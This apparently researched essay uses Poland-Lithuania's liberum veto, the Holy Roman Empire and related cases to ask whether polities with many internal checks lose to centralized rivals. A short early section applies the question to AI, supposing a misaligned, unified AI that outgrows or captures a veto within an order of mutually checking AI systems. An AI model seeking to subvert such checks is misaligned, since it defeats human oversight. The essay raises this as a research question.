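# Whether polities with strong internal checks lose to centralized rivals, and what that implies for an order of mutually checking AI systems

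## How checks can weaken a state against its rivals

A check is a power that one party holds to delay, block or punish the action of another. For example, a parliament can refuse taxes, a king can withhold assent from a law, and a court can convict a minister. People usually defend or attack checks for their effects inside a country, but checks also matter outside it, because a state that needs the consent of many parties to act may have a neighbour that needs the consent of only one. Political theorists have long asked whether states with strong internal checks tend to lose to centralized rivals, and economic historians are still studying the question.

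Much of the concern that checks weaken a state comes from three European polities. Prussia, Austria and Russia divided up Poland-Lithuania, a large republic of nobles with an elected king, in partitions between 1772 and 1795. French troops overran the Dutch Republic, a federation of seven provinces, in 1795. The Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of German princes, bishops and towns, dissolved in 1806 under pressure from Napoleon. All three let many parties block common action and fell to states where far fewer people could do so.

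### The terms

A veto holder is a person or body who must consent before a decision takes effect. George Tsebelis calls this a veto player in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). He argues that a political system becomes less able to change policy as veto holders become more numerous, as each becomes more united internally, and as their aims diverge, so two who want the same thing barely obstruct change.

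Under a unanimity rule, any one voter can veto a proposal. The effect of a veto depends on the default outcome, which is what happens when the parties do not agree. A veto protects the taxpayer if a tax lapses each year unless an assembly renews it, but it protects the treasury if the tax is permanent until someone repeals it.

An absolutist state is a monarchy whose ruler can tax, legislate and make war without the regular consent of an assembly. A fiscal-military state raises large regular taxes and loans and spends them on a standing army or navy. Most early modern governments spent most of their money on the military. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, put the share at 80% or more. A state can be both absolutist and fiscal-military, but a government can also tax heavily for war with a parliament's agreement.

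Republics and estates (the assemblies of nobles, clergy and towns that bargained with a prince over taxes) wanted checks because they had good reason to fear a ruler who could make a law, enforce it and judge the offenders himself. James Madison, in *The Federalist 47* (1788), called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", whether one person or many held them, and even if the people had elected the holders. He took the maxim from Montesquieu and read it narrowly. Branches may interfere with each other, as the British king could by vetoing a bill, so long as nobody who holds the whole of one power also holds the whole of another. A week later, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), he proposed giving each office-holder the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others, so that ambition counteracts ambition. But he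 said a government must be able to control the governed before it is obliged to control itself. He also distrusted an absolute veto for the executive, who might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might treacherously abuse it in a crisis.

### Four ways to lose

A state with strong internal checks can lose to a rival because it decides late. In *The Federalist 22* (1787), Alexander Hamilton described what happens in an emergency when the government must act but a majority cannot outvote a stubborn minority. The majority gives way to get anything done, so the country adopts the minority's policy after a delay. Sometimes the two sides cannot agree on any terms, and the government does nothing.

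Hamilton was campaigning for a stronger union and had every reason to stress the weaknesses of the existing one. But Fritz Scharpf, in *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), found much the same problem in peacetime West Germany, where the federal government and the states (the Länder) ran certain programmes jointly. In the early 1970s they agreed on sensible economic criteria for regional subsidies, and most of the money went to thinly industrialized areas along the eastern border. Then the recession after 1974 hit old industrial regions that had been too prosperous to qualify. The governments could not agree to move the money, and the most the federal government could get was permission to spend extra while the old subsidies continued. Scharpf adds that small groups of governments tend to drift into unanimity even where no rule requires it, because each would rather forgo some good decisions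 than risk being outvoted on a bad one. The case is evidence that the mechanism operates in a rich country at peace, but it is weak evidence of how much delay harms a state at war.

A checked state may also fail to raise money. A tax costs particular people something now, and if the default is no tax, anyone with a veto can spare his own constituents by withholding consent. The evidence for this is mixed. Karaman and Pamuk (2013), in *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe*, compiled the central tax revenues of twelve states from 1500 to 1800 and expressed them per head, in days of an unskilled worker's wages. By the end of the eighteenth century, Poland-Lithuania still collected less than five days' wages per head, while Austria and Prussia had reached 10 to 20, which fits the argument. But the Dutch Republic, which also had many vetoes, collected more than 20, the highest figure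 of the twelve.

Across their whole sample, Karaman and Pamuk found no significant difference in how much revenue representative and authoritarian regimes raised, but a difference appeared when they also accounted for the type of economy. Under the pressure of war, representative regimes did better in urban, commercial economies and authoritarian ones did better in rural economies. Karaman and Pamuk argue that this is because town elites tended to cooperate with a central state, landed elites tended to resist it, and an assembly made whichever elite sat in it better organized. On this account, a veto over taxes reduces revenue mainly when the people who hold it oppose funding the state.

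The third danger is that an outsider bribes someone who holds a veto, as foreign courts did with deputies in Poland. Hamilton thought republics were especially open to this. A hereditary monarch has so large a stake in his kingdom that a foreign power can hardly offer him enough to betray it, but an elected deputy may find that a bribe exceeds his share of the common good. Hamilton cited a letter in which, if he remembered correctly, the Earl of Chesterfield said that an important negotiation with the Dutch depended on getting one deputy a major's commission. In Sweden, by Hamilton's account, France and England took turns buying the parties so openly that the public lost patience, and a king with very limited powers made himself absolute in a single day. Sweden remained independent, so the harm in this case was the loss of the checks themselves.

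Finally, a checked state may be unable to repair its own rules, because abolishing a veto usually requires the consent of whoever holds it. This is the most serious of the four weaknesses, since a state that could change its rules could in time fix the other three. According to Gennaioli and Voth, reforms in Poland failed because the Sejm, the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, required unanimity. Germany's joint programmes are again a modern and much milder case. *No exit from the joint decision trap?* (Scharpf, 2005) examines a high-powered commission, set up in 2003, that failed to agree on how to reform the federal system. A reform did pass in 2006, after the two largest parties had formed a government together, which is roughly what one would expect from Tsebelis's point about veto holders with similar aims.

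Such a deadlock can also break when the default on a second issue hurts the governments that are blocking change. Scharpf's main example outside Germany is the farm policy of the European Community, which supported prices at a cost of more than 6 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account) in 1976 and 16.5 billion in 1984. The policy continued unless every member government agreed to change it, and the governments whose farmers gained from it did not want to. But the Community was running out of money, and raising more also required unanimity. Britain and West Germany, the large net contributors, could now threaten to withhold their own consent, and in 1984 they got some modest changes, including milk quotas.

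### Falling behind and being swallowed

These weaknesses can lead to two outcomes. A state is outcompeted when it falls behind its rivals in resources such as money, soldiers and ships, and it is absorbed when it loses its independence. Poland-Lithuania suffered both. Gennaioli and Voth report that its revenue was half of England's in 1500 but only 5% of England's in 1780. England did not want Polish territory, and a country can fall behind for a long time without harm if nobody nearby wants to take advantage. A state can also be absorbed without first falling behind, as the Dutch Republic was when French troops overran it while it still taxed more per head than any of its competitors.

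Late decisions and empty treasuries mostly cause a state to fall behind its rivals. But an outsider who buys a veto can gain control over the state's policy before any army crosses the border.

Gennaioli and Voth also suggest why a state that has begun to fall behind might then fall behind faster. In their model, two rulers decide how much to spend on centralizing their tax systems, knowing that they may fight and that the loser forfeits revenue to the winner. While money matters little in war, neither has much reason to centralize. Once money decides wars, the ruler of a cohesive country invests heavily. The ruler of a divided country would have to buy off or fight every local power holder, so he rationally gives up on centralizing because his chances of winning are poor. "Divided" in this model means that centralizing is expensive. Formal vetoes might be one reason for that, but the model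 does not represent them separately.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

Take a chamber of 170 members, roughly the size of the Sejm's lower house in the sixteenth century. Suppose that each member consents to a given proposal with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all of them consent is 0.99 multiplied by itself 170 times:

0.99^170 ≈ 0.18

So a proposal that practically everybody likes fails more than four times in five. For an even chance of success, each member would have to consent with a probability of about 0.996. Unanimity is easier to reach in small bodies, but still difficult. If seven voters, the number of Dutch provinces, each consent with probability 0.90, they all agree only about 48% of the time (0.9^7).

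What does the damage is the demand for the very last votes. The table compares four rules in the same chamber of 170.

| Rule | Votes that pass a proposal | Bribes that stop it, if everyone else is in favour | Chance of passing, each voter at 0.99 | Chance of passing, each voter at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 86 | 85 | Above 99.9% | Above 99.9% |
| Two thirds | 114 | 57 | Above 99.9% | Above 99.9% |
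| Four fifths | 136 | 35 | Above 99.9% | Above 99.9% |
| Unanimity | 170 | 1 | About 18% | About 1 in 60 million |

The 18% figure is based on 170 deputies voting independently, but real deputies talk to each other, follow patrons and read the same pamphlets. This makes their votes correlated, so unanimity is more likely than the calculation suggests. A sponsor can also revise a proposal until the last objector gives in. However, a deputy who knows that his vote is indispensable has a reason to refuse even a proposal he likes, because he may get something for changing his mind. The 18% is best read as an illustration of how quickly small chances of objection add up, not as an estimate of how any actual parliament performed.

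The bribes column depends less on independence. Under unanimity, a saboteur can stop a popular measure by buying one vote, and he can choose the cheapest of the 170. Under majority rule, he has to buy about half the chamber. Hamilton made the same argument using an example from war. If the country needs peace, an ally wants the fighting to continue, and making peace takes two thirds of the votes, the ally has to corrupt only a little over a third.

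Majority rule offers this much protection only when the majority is large. If a chamber splits 90 to 80, changing five votes is enough to kill the proposal. Unanimity also protects better against a rival who wants to buy an action rather than block one. A foreign power that wants a chamber of 170 to pass a harmful treaty must win 86 votes under majority rule and all 170 under unanimity. Hamilton granted that people feel safe under a demanding rule because nothing improper is likely to get through, but he complained that they forget how much harm comes from preventing what is necessary. Unanimity is therefore a good defence when a state can live with the default outcome of nothing happening, but a dangerous one when there is an army on its border.

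### The price of being outvoted

None of this means that the fewest vetoes are best. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, two founders of the economic study of constitutions, set out the trade-off in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine one person choosing a voting rule before he knows which questions will come up. Let *n* be the number of people, out of a group of *N*, who must agree before the group acts. He faces two costs:

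- C(*n*), the external cost: what he expects to lose when others take decisions against his interest. It falls as *n* rises and reaches zero at *n* = *N*, since he can then block anything that hurts him.
- D(*n*), the decision cost: the time and effort of getting *n* people to agree. It rises with *n*, and very steeply near *N*.

He picks the *n* that minimizes C(*n*) + D(*n*). For most ordinary government business, that number is fewer than everybody.

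The steep rise near unanimity comes from bargaining. When a proposal needs only some of the votes, a member who asks too much gets nothing, because the others turn to someone else. If every vote is needed, nothing can pass without his consent, so he can try to claim the whole gain from the agreement in return for it. In a chamber of 170, the claims could add up to 170 times what there is to share. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, Buchanan and Tullock point to towns where a zoning change passes unless 20% of the nearby property owners protest. They argue that getting the consent of 80% is far easier than getting 100%, because even a stubborn owner will tend to accept an offer when he doubts that enough neighbours will join him in refusing.

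Buchanan and Tullock's theory recommends different voting rules for different decisions. Where a decision could take away someone's property or basic rights, the external costs C(*n*) stay high until nearly everyone must agree, so a sensible person may insist on near-unanimity and accept the delays. Nobles who demanded a veto over new taxes were making roughly this calculation. Buchanan and Tullock accept that dictatorship is efficient in the sense that it has the lowest decision costs, but only someone who expected the dictator to agree with him would choose it. Their theory is bleak about sharply divided societies, where people refuse anything short of near-unanimity because they have the most to fear from a hostile majority, and where near-unanimity is also hardest to reach.

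The theory leaves out foreign enemies. A foreign enemy increases D(*n*), because each month of haggling also lets a rival gain ground, so the best rule shifts towards fewer vetoes. This shift has a limit, because a ruler who can start wars alone can also ruin his subjects by starting a bad one.

### Prussia

The rival in these arguments is often Prussia, an absolutist, fiscal-military state. Gennaioli and Voth reproduce figures showing that its army grew from about 37,000 men in 1700 to 181,000 in 1780. In 1740 it attacked Austria and took Silesia, a rich province, where it more than doubled the annual tax yield. Historians generally credit two changes for this increase. Prussia suppressed the Silesian estates, which had represented regional interests, and it replaced tax farmers (private contractors who collected taxes for a profit) with salaried officials. Only the first change removed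 a check. The second improved administration, which a state with a parliament can also do, so absolutism cannot explain all of the increase.

Conquest then helped to pay for more war. During the Seven Years War (1756–1763), Frederick the Great of Prussia extracted between 55 and 82 million thaler from occupied Saxony, Mecklenburg and Pomerania, which covered between a third and a half of his war costs. When a weak state lost territory, its revenue helped fund the stronger state's army, and it fell further behind. The Prussian army's growth from 37,000 to 181,000 therefore partly reflects the land Prussia gained, and does not cleanly measure how much one ruler could extract from a fixed population. The army also did not make Prussia safe, since Napoleon defeated it in a single campaign in 1806, the same year that the Holy Roman Empire ended.

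### The question for AI

Some proposals for keeping advanced AI safe rely on a multi-AI order, in which several separate AI systems, with the humans behind them, check one another. The most dangerous rival to such an order would be an AI system that is both misaligned and unified. A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A unified system is one AI, or many copies of one, acting on a single set of goals without needing consent from others. Would such a rival outgrow the checked order, or absorb it by gaining control of one of its vetoes, before the order could agree on a response?

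## Poland-Lithuania and the liberum veto

The liberum veto (Latin for "free veto") was the right of a single deputy to end a session of the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, the Sejm, and void everything it had passed. A deputy used it by calling out "Nie pozwalam!" ("I do not allow!"). Deputies broke up sessions with it from the middle of the seventeenth century until the second half of the eighteenth, and foreign governments paid some of them to do it. Many historians regard the veto as a major cause of the country's collapse. But the neighbours who divided the country had worked for decades to keep the veto in force, and Russia invaded a year after the Poles abolished it.

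### How one objection voided a session

Three parties made the law in Poland-Lithuania: the king, a Senate whose members he appointed, and a chamber of deputies chosen by the nobles, who were roughly a tenth of the population. From 1505, no law could bind the whole country unless all three approved it. Many other European kings could still issue edicts when they quarrelled with an assembly. The Polish king could propose laws and refuse them, but he could not rule by decree, so when the Sejm passed nothing, nobody else could legislate for the whole country.

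A session went through four steps:

1. The nobles of each region met in a local assembly, the sejmik, where they elected deputies and gave them instructions. By 1600 there were 74 of these assemblies.
2. The deputies and senators debated for up to six weeks.
3. The two chambers agreed on bills one at a time, but an agreed bill was not yet law.
4. At the end of the session, the king gave his assent to all the bills together.

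If the session ended before the fourth step, none of the bills became law, including those that nobody had opposed. A deputy who disliked one tax could stop it only by also blocking the army's pay, the new coinage rules and whatever else the chamber had agreed on. He could also threaten to do so, which gave him leverage even when he had no objection to most of the programme.

The nobles required unanimity because they considered all regions equal, and each deputy acted for his own region and answered to it. A majority that overrode the deputies of one regional assembly (sejmik) violated that equality. The sejmiks decided by majority vote, so the unanimity rule protected each region against the others but did little for a noble whose own neighbours outvoted him. Unanimity is hard to reach in a chamber of 170 deputies, even when nearly all of them favour a proposal.

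A failed Sejm cost the crown tax revenue. Polish kings had promised in 1355 and 1374 not to levy new taxes without the nobles' consent, so the crown had very few permanent taxes. Each successful Sejm issued a tax for the whole country. In years without a successful Sejm, the king had to approach every sejmik separately, and some accepted the tax while others refused.

The timetable also helped anyone who wanted a session to fail, because they could use up the time by talking. According to Teologia Polityczna, a Polish magazine, a law of 1633 barred the Sejm from extending its debates beyond six weeks and required it to start concluding its business five days before the deadline. The deputies did not sit on Sundays and holidays, so they had well under 42 working days to find money for the army and deal with requests from dozens of sejmiks.

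### From consensus to veto

This system worked for most of the sixteenth century. The Sejm met often and usually finished its business. Deputies aimed for general agreement, and when one objected, the others persuaded or intimidated him into backing down. Any objection that remained usually defeated only the bill in question. At the Sejm of 1611, for example, objections blocked some resolutions, but others passed.

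Instructions from the sejmiks also left deputies some freedom at first. In *Parliamentarism in Northern and East‑Central Europe in the Long Eighteenth Century* (Szijártó, Blockmans and Kontler, 2025), the historian Richard Butterwick finds that instructions became more common in the mid-sixteenth century but hardly restricted deputies in practice. A century later the sejmiks were sending restrictive ones, and deputies increasingly used the veto to carry them out. A deputy who had to follow orders from home could not accept a compromise that his electors had not foreseen, so the old methods of persuasion stopped working on him.

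In 1652 Władysław Siciński, a deputy from Trakai in Lithuania, objected to extending the Sejm's session past its legal time limit. People often call this the first liberum veto, although he was not rejecting any law. He showed that one deputy could keep a session from concluding, and no bill could become law until the session concluded.

The country was then fighting a Cossack uprising, and within a few years it was also at war with Russia and Sweden. King John Casimir and his supporters wanted to elect the next king while the current one was still alive, to avoid a dangerous gap between reigns. The magnates, the richest nobles, feared that this would turn the elective monarchy back into a hereditary one. They insisted on a single deputy's right to end the proceedings, which would let them block any such change. The quarrel became a civil war in the 1660s. The king lost and abdicated in 1668,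 and the following year the victors entrenched the liberum veto in the country's fundamental laws.

In 1669, Adam Olizar, a deputy from Kyiv, broke up a Sejm in Kraków before it had finished deliberating. In 1688 a session ended before the deputies had elected their marshal, who presided over the chamber. During the reign of John III Sobieski (1674–1696), vetoes broke up half of all Sejms, and nobles began to use the veto in the local assemblies too.

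### What the nobles gained

The political scientist Dalibor Roháč credits the veto with constraining the monarch and helping to make "rule of law, religious tolerance and limited constitutional government" normal in Poland while religious hatred and despotism devastated much of Europe. The nobles had good reason to worry about their kings. Augustus II and Augustus III, who reigned for most of the period from 1697 to 1763, also ruled Saxony, where they were used to absolute power, and they tried to govern Poland by intimidation and force. With the veto in place, they could not turn the country into an absolutist state.

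Roháč's defence fits the older practice of consensus better than the power to break a whole session. Poland's guarantee of religious equality, the Warsaw Confederation, dates from 1573, about eighty years before Siciński's veto. By the 1760s, after a century of the liberum veto, the position of Protestants and Orthodox Christians had worsened considerably. The liberty in question also belonged mostly to nobles. As central authority weakened, landlords raised rents and tightened serfdom, and no royal official could stop them.

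Still, Roháč is right that the nobles wanted protection against a king who would take away their rights, and that the veto gave it to them. For a long time the drawback was poor government, which may have seemed acceptable to landowners who wanted little government anyway. The drawback became much more serious once their neighbours had large standing armies.

### Who broke the sessions

About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them, or about 35%, failed to pass any legislation. Accounts agree on the number of failures but differ on how many Sejms met in total. This report uses 150 because that total covers the same period as the failures. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of the 53 failures to the liberum veto. The other 21 failed for other reasons.

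Sessions also became much less likely to pass legislation over time, which the average doesn't show. Under Augustus II, from 1697 to 1733, only 8 of 18 sessions passed legislation. Under Augustus III, who reigned for the next thirty years, only one did, in 1736.

Jędruch counts 28 broken sessions between 1697 and 1763, and attributes 11 to Russia and 7 each to Prussia and France. If no session is counted under two countries, foreign courts were behind 25 of the 28. These attributions call for some caution, because bribes were rarely documented and a deputy might accept foreign money for a veto that he or his patron wanted anyway. Jędruch's two counts are also hard to reconcile. If all 28 sessions ended by veto, only four of his 32 vetoes remain for the years before 1697, which seems too few given the many wrecked Sejms under Sobieski. Either some of the 28 ended in other ways, or the total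 of 32 is too low.

Even with these doubts, foreign interference was clearly routine. France had a share in it, though it did not border Poland and took no part in the partitions. A foreign court could interfere without an army nearby by working through a single deputy.

The domestic quarrel that had produced the veto also continued. The economic historian Mikołaj Malinowski found that vetoes became significantly more likely as a king's reign neared its end. He takes this as a sign that each approaching election revived the fight over how to choose the next king. Foreign courts were paying for vetoes in a country where many nobles already wanted to use them.

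### What the veto cost

A broken Sejm left the government unable to tax or reform. Malinowski studied the price of rye in Polish cities from 1505 to 1772 to find out whether it also damaged ordinary trade. If rye is much more expensive in Warsaw than in Lublin, merchants can profit by carrying it from Lublin to Warsaw until the price difference no longer covers the cost of the trade. A wide, lasting price gap is therefore a sign that trade between the two cities is expensive.

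Malinowski used prices from Gdańsk, Warsaw, Kraków, Lublin, Lviv and Königsberg. He measured the Sejm's work in two ways. The first was the number of days each year that it sat in sessions that reached a proper conclusion. The second was a yearly score, based on its published acts, of how many of eight areas of economic life it regulated for the whole country. These areas included taxes, tolls, coinage, and weights and measures. For comparison, he used Augsburg, Leipzig, Munich and Breslau, cities in the Holy Roman Empire with a similar climate but outside the Sejm's authority.

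Price gaps between Polish cities widened after the 1660s relative to those between the German ones. In the year-by-year analysis, each additional day of a successful session was associated with a price gap about 0.7% smaller the following year. A typical successful session lasted around 50 days, so Malinowski estimates it lowered the cost of trade by about 35%. By the other measure, each additional area of regulation was associated with a fall of 6% to 9%. A typical session regulated three areas, for a total of 18% to 27%. He warns that these figures show only the rough scale of the effect.

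The best-supported explanations are uniform taxes and standard measures. A merchant who buys grain by one town's measure and sells it by another's has to work out what he is getting, and may be cheated. Malinowski quotes a sejmik in the Dobrzyń region that ordered seven towns to use the grain measure set by an act of the Sejm. The Sejm repeated such orders many times, which suggests towns often ignored them, but no other institution was trying to standardize measures across the country.

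A failed session also suspended enforcement. The Sejm served as the highest court for powerful individuals, and it appointed commissioners who travelled to check that landowners and tax collectors charged only the legal tolls. The court and the commissioners worked only while the Sejm was in session, so landowners who wanted to set up private tolls had little to fear when a session broke up.

The divergence between Polish and German cities after the 1660s may partly reflect improvement in Germany. The Empire's own assembly, the Reichstag, sat permanently from 1663, and Malinowski treats this as an increase in central authority. The analysis of Polish cities alone does not have this problem, and it also shows smaller price gaps after productive sessions.

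A third factor, most obviously war, could also have both broken up sessions and disrupted trade. Malinowski controlled for war deaths, temperature, wages and interest rates, and the result held when he looked only at years of peace. He found no relationship between grain prices and vetoes, so bad harvests do not seem to have caused the vetoes. He also used the stage of the king's reign to predict how active the Sejm would be, assuming that this stage affected rye prices only through parliament. That assumption is debatable because foreign armies sometimes took part in royal elections. Overall, the evidence that a working Sejm made trade cheaper is still fairly good.

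The decline of the treasury is easier to see but harder to attribute to the veto. Poland's revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to 5% in 1780, though much of that relative fall came from the enormous growth of English revenue. Malinowski's figures show that Poland also collected less in absolute terms after the sixteenth century than before. By the 1760s its army had shrunk to around 16,000 men, while Russia had 300,000 and Prussia and Austria had about 200,000 each.

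### An oligarchy and a weak king

The nobles let the paralysis continue despite these costs, even though they owned most of what the state protected and so should have wanted it to survive. In *Incredible commitment* (2025), Malinowski used the genealogies of senators to trace the concentration of power among the great families and found that an oligarchy had formed. He argues that its most powerful members had gained so much influence of their own that they no longer had a strong interest in keeping the state going.

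This made political bargains unreliable. Suppose two magnates agree to support a tax, each on condition that the other keeps his word. If either can prosper without the state, he need not fear its collapse, and the other has little reason to trust his promise. A strong king might have judged such disputes and punished whoever broke an agreement. Malinowski argues that the Polish king's power was too limited for him to do this, and presents the case as a challenge to the usual view that limits on royal power are beneficial.

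On this account, Poland-Lithuania's trouble came partly from lacking an arbiter, and removing the veto alone might not have fixed it. The genealogies are good evidence that a closed elite existed but weaker evidence of what its members wanted, since a list of ancestors cannot show why a senator refused a compromise.

The career of Prince Karol Stanisław Radziwiłł, the richest person in the country, gives some idea of how such a man behaved. Curtis Murphy, in a volume edited by Szijártó and colleagues, describes how Radziwiłł fought Russian influence in 1763, lost and went into exile. A year later the Czartoryski family and their party moved to restrict the liberum veto. Catherine the Great then rehabilitated Radziwiłł and used his large network of clients against the Czartoryskis and their party. He later joined another revolt against Russia, lost again, and again recovered his estates with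 Catherine's help.

Even Radziwiłł could not simply give orders, because his clients were nobles who expected him to speak of liberty and equality and to act accordingly. Defending the veto was therefore popular as well as profitable. Russia could present itself as the friend of Polish freedom, and thousands of minor nobles who had never received a bribe would agree.

### Deciding by majority

Polish law offered a way around the veto. Nobles could form a confederation, an association to pursue a particular aim. The law allowed this even when the aim was to resist the king. A Sejm that met as a confederation decided by majority vote, so a single deputy could not stop it. This procedure became more common in the eighteenth century, and between 1733 and 1744 more and more nobles accepted that a confederated Sejm could keep debating despite a deputy's objection.

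In 1764 reformers used a confederated Sejm to weaken the liberum veto and remove it from treasury and economic matters. The veto therefore did not always make reform legally impossible, since a confederation with enough support could change the state's rules without the consent of every deputy.

But a confederation was a poor substitute for ordinary majority rule. Its supporters had to organize it outside the normal procedure, and their opponents could form a rival one. Several confederations ended in civil war, and a government needs to be able to pass a routine budget without that risk.

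Foreign powers could also use the procedure. Requiring unanimity makes it hard to buy approval for a harmful treaty, but in a confederated Sejm an outsider needs only a majority, which he may get by surrounding the building with troops. Russia and its allies therefore used the veto to block decisions and confederations to get them passed. Even the reforming Sejm of 1764 met under the protection of Russian troops, whom the Czartoryskis had invited.

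### The neighbours guarantee the veto

Poland's neighbours worked together to keep it weak. The historian Jacek Kordel (2017), in *The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth in Alliance Treaties*, dates the country's loss of sovereignty to Russia to the first decade of the eighteenth century. He argues that the treaties its neighbours then made with each other both reflected its dependence and deepened it. When Augustus II tried to free himself from Russian influence in 1719, Peter the Great allied with Prussia to stop him. For the rest of the century, the two powers sought to keep Poland weak and without allies.

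The veto suited this policy. In *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej*, the historian Zofia Zielińska describes how Russia, with Prussian help, carefully protected the veto because it wanted sessions to achieve nothing, or preferably to break up, so that they could not pass reforms. In a speech on 16 May 1764, Andrzej Zamoyski, a future chancellor, urged the deputies to abolish the veto and decide everything by majority. Russia and Prussia had accepted some smaller reforms in return for decrees they wanted, but they opposed Zamoyski's programme, as did many Polish nobles, and it failed. When the new king, Stanisław August Poniatowski, introduced a national customs tariff, Frederick the Great of Prussia objected, and the king soon abandoned it.

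In 1767 Russia went further. Catherine and Frederick stirred up a conflict over the rights of religious minorities and declared their support for the nobles' liberties. Russian troops gathered outside Warsaw in support of a conservative confederation. The Russian ambassador, Nicholas Repnin, dominated the Sejm that followed and had four prominent opponents seized and imprisoned. In 1768 this Sejm approved the Cardinal Laws, which declared five principles unalterable:

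- the election of kings
- the liberum veto
- the right to renounce allegiance to the king and rebel against him
- the nobles' exclusive right to hold office and own land
- the landowners' power over their peasants

Catherine personally guaranteed them, which in effect gave the Empress of Russia a veto over changes to the Polish constitution, even when a Polish majority wanted to abolish the liberum veto. Deputies could not persuade her or leave her out of a confederation, as they could with a stubborn colleague.

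Some nobles took up arms against Russian control in the Bar Confederation of 1768. Russia defeated them in 1772, and that August Russia, Prussia and Austria signed a treaty that took about a third of Poland-Lithuania's territory and population, some 4 million people. The three powers justified the annexation by pointing to anarchy in the country, although Russia had guaranteed the liberum veto, one of the main causes of that anarchy, four years earlier.

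The three powers then wanted the Sejm to approve the partition, which took a third of the country. Only 102 of about 200 deputies attended the session that opened in 1773. One of them, Tadeusz Rejtan, protested. The liberum veto had let individual deputies wreck dozens of sessions, but this Sejm too had formed a confederation, so one man's objection could not stop it. The deputies ratified the treaty, and by 1775 Prussia and Austria had joined Russia in guaranteeing the Cardinal Laws.

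### The constitution of 1791 and the last partitions

The first partition persuaded many Poles that the state had to reform or perish. They got their chance when Russia went to war with the Ottoman Empire and had fewer troops to spare. The Sejm that opened in 1788 sat for four years and, because it was confederated, could decide by majority. On 3 May 1791 it adopted a written constitution, the first of its kind in Europe.

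The constitution abolished the liberum veto, which had let a single deputy stop everything, and made majority rule permanent. Each deputy now represented the whole nation, and his sejmik could still instruct him but could not bind him. Butterwick traces this idea of representation partly to the British Parliament. The new system kept a separation of powers and checks between them, and parliament could still refuse the king, so the Poles were not copying the absolutist states next door.

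The constitution also gave townspeople more political rights and put the peasants under the government's protection. Magnates who opposed it formed the Targowica Confederation and asked Russia to intervene, citing the abolition of the old Cardinal Laws. Frederick William II of Prussia abandoned his alliance with Poland and sided with Catherine. Russia invaded in 1792 and won.

The constitution had lasted less than 19 months. In 1793 another confederated Sejm, meeting at Grodno under pressure from Russia and Prussia, annulled it, restored the Cardinal Laws and ratified a second partition. The third partition, in 1795, eliminated what was left of the country, and Poland and Lithuania did not become independent again until 1918.

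### Whether the veto caused the fall

The order of events is evidence against the view that the veto alone destroyed the state. Poland-Lithuania lost a third of its territory while the Cardinal Laws protected the veto, but it lost the rest after adopting majority rule in the constitution of 1791. That reform provoked the Russian invasion. If Russia and Prussia had cared only about anarchy on their borders, they should have welcomed it.

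The same events also show how much the veto mattered. Russia and Prussia spent decades protecting it with bribes, treaties and troops, which they would hardly have done if they thought it did Poland no harm. They could have been wrong about its importance, but they knew Polish politics well and were risking their own money. Their behaviour is perhaps better evidence of the veto's effects than the complaints of Polish reformers, who had an interest in blaming it.

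Responsibility also shifted over time. Between 1652 and about 1700, Polish nobles chose the veto and fought a civil war against their king. The decline of the Sejm in those years was mostly their own doing, though the wars of the 1650s would have damaged any government. After Russia became dominant, Poles could no longer abolish the veto without foreign permission. Kordel, writing in the volume edited by Szijártó and colleagues, describes a circle in which the state's weakness helped preserve the veto and the veto further weakened the state. In his account, Russian and Prussian intervention did the most to defeat attempts to introduce majority voting, but the magnates and many other nobles also resisted the change.

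It is less certain that earlier majority rule would have saved the country. Karaman and Pamuk found that landed elites tended to resist a central state, so a majority of Polish landowners might have voted down the taxes needed for an army of 100,000 men. The Sejm would then have failed to fund the state even without the veto. The constitution of 1791 did not last long enough to settle this.

Sweden was another monarchy with a powerful assembly, the riksdag, which effectively governed the country from 1719 to 1772. Joakim Scherp, also in that volume, finds that the riksdag adopted majority voting between 1719 and 1723, largely because it had too much business to wait for everyone to agree. It also stopped binding its members to instructions from home. Sweden remained independent even after the royal coup that Hamilton described. The comparison with Poland-Lithuania is loose, since Sweden had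 a different location and a different society, with a large class of free peasants. But it shows that a strong assembly could give up unanimity without first giving up its power over the king.

An all-powerful king would not have been a sure remedy either, since he could have raised a larger army and then lost it in a foolish war. Polskie Tradycje's *Models of Authority in the Polish Political Tradition and Poland’s Effectiveness* points out that Polish leaders made both brilliant and disastrous decisions under both centralized and decentralized government.

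The veto alone probably would not have destroyed Poland-Lithuania if three strong neighbours had not wanted its land. But those neighbours would have had a much harder task against a state that had been able to tax and reform for the previous century. The veto did its damage mainly by delaying reform. In the 1650s the Poles could have kept majority rule possible and argued about the details among themselves. By 1791 they had to introduce it while Russia was busy elsewhere, and they ran out of time when the Russian army came back.

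## The Holy Roman Empire and the growth of strong states inside it

The Holy Roman Empire had more than 300 members, which historians call imperial estates, under an elected emperor. They included princes, bishops, abbots, counts and towns. From the middle of the fifteenth century the emperor was nearly always a Habsburg, the ruler of Austria. No single estate could void a law, so the Empire avoided the paralysis of the Polish Sejm. But two of its members, Austria and Prussia, built armies larger than the Empire's own, and after that the Empire could enforce its common rules against a small duchy but not against a king with 80,000 soldiers.

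### How the Diet made a law

The estates met in the Imperial Diet (Reichstag), which sat permanently at Regensburg from 1663. It had three colleges: the electors, who chose the emperor; the other princes; and the free cities. Each college decided by majority. In the princes' college, a duke had his own vote, while all the counts shared four votes and most abbots and abbesses shared two.

GHDI's *The Imperial War Constitution* (1681-82), a translated defence law, records how the Diet's colleges worked together. Emperor Leopold I sent the Diet a decree asking the estates to consider the Empire's security. The colleges agreed on a plan, which became binding when he ratified it. The emperor and each of the three colleges could therefore veto a law, although the electors and princes usually settled a matter between themselves before the cities had much say.

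If the colleges disagreed, the existing law stayed in force. But each measure passed or failed separately, and because the Diet never adjourned, nobody could block its other business by delaying until the session ended. Permanent sessions also slowed decisions, because envoys wrote home for instructions and the Diet waited for the replies.

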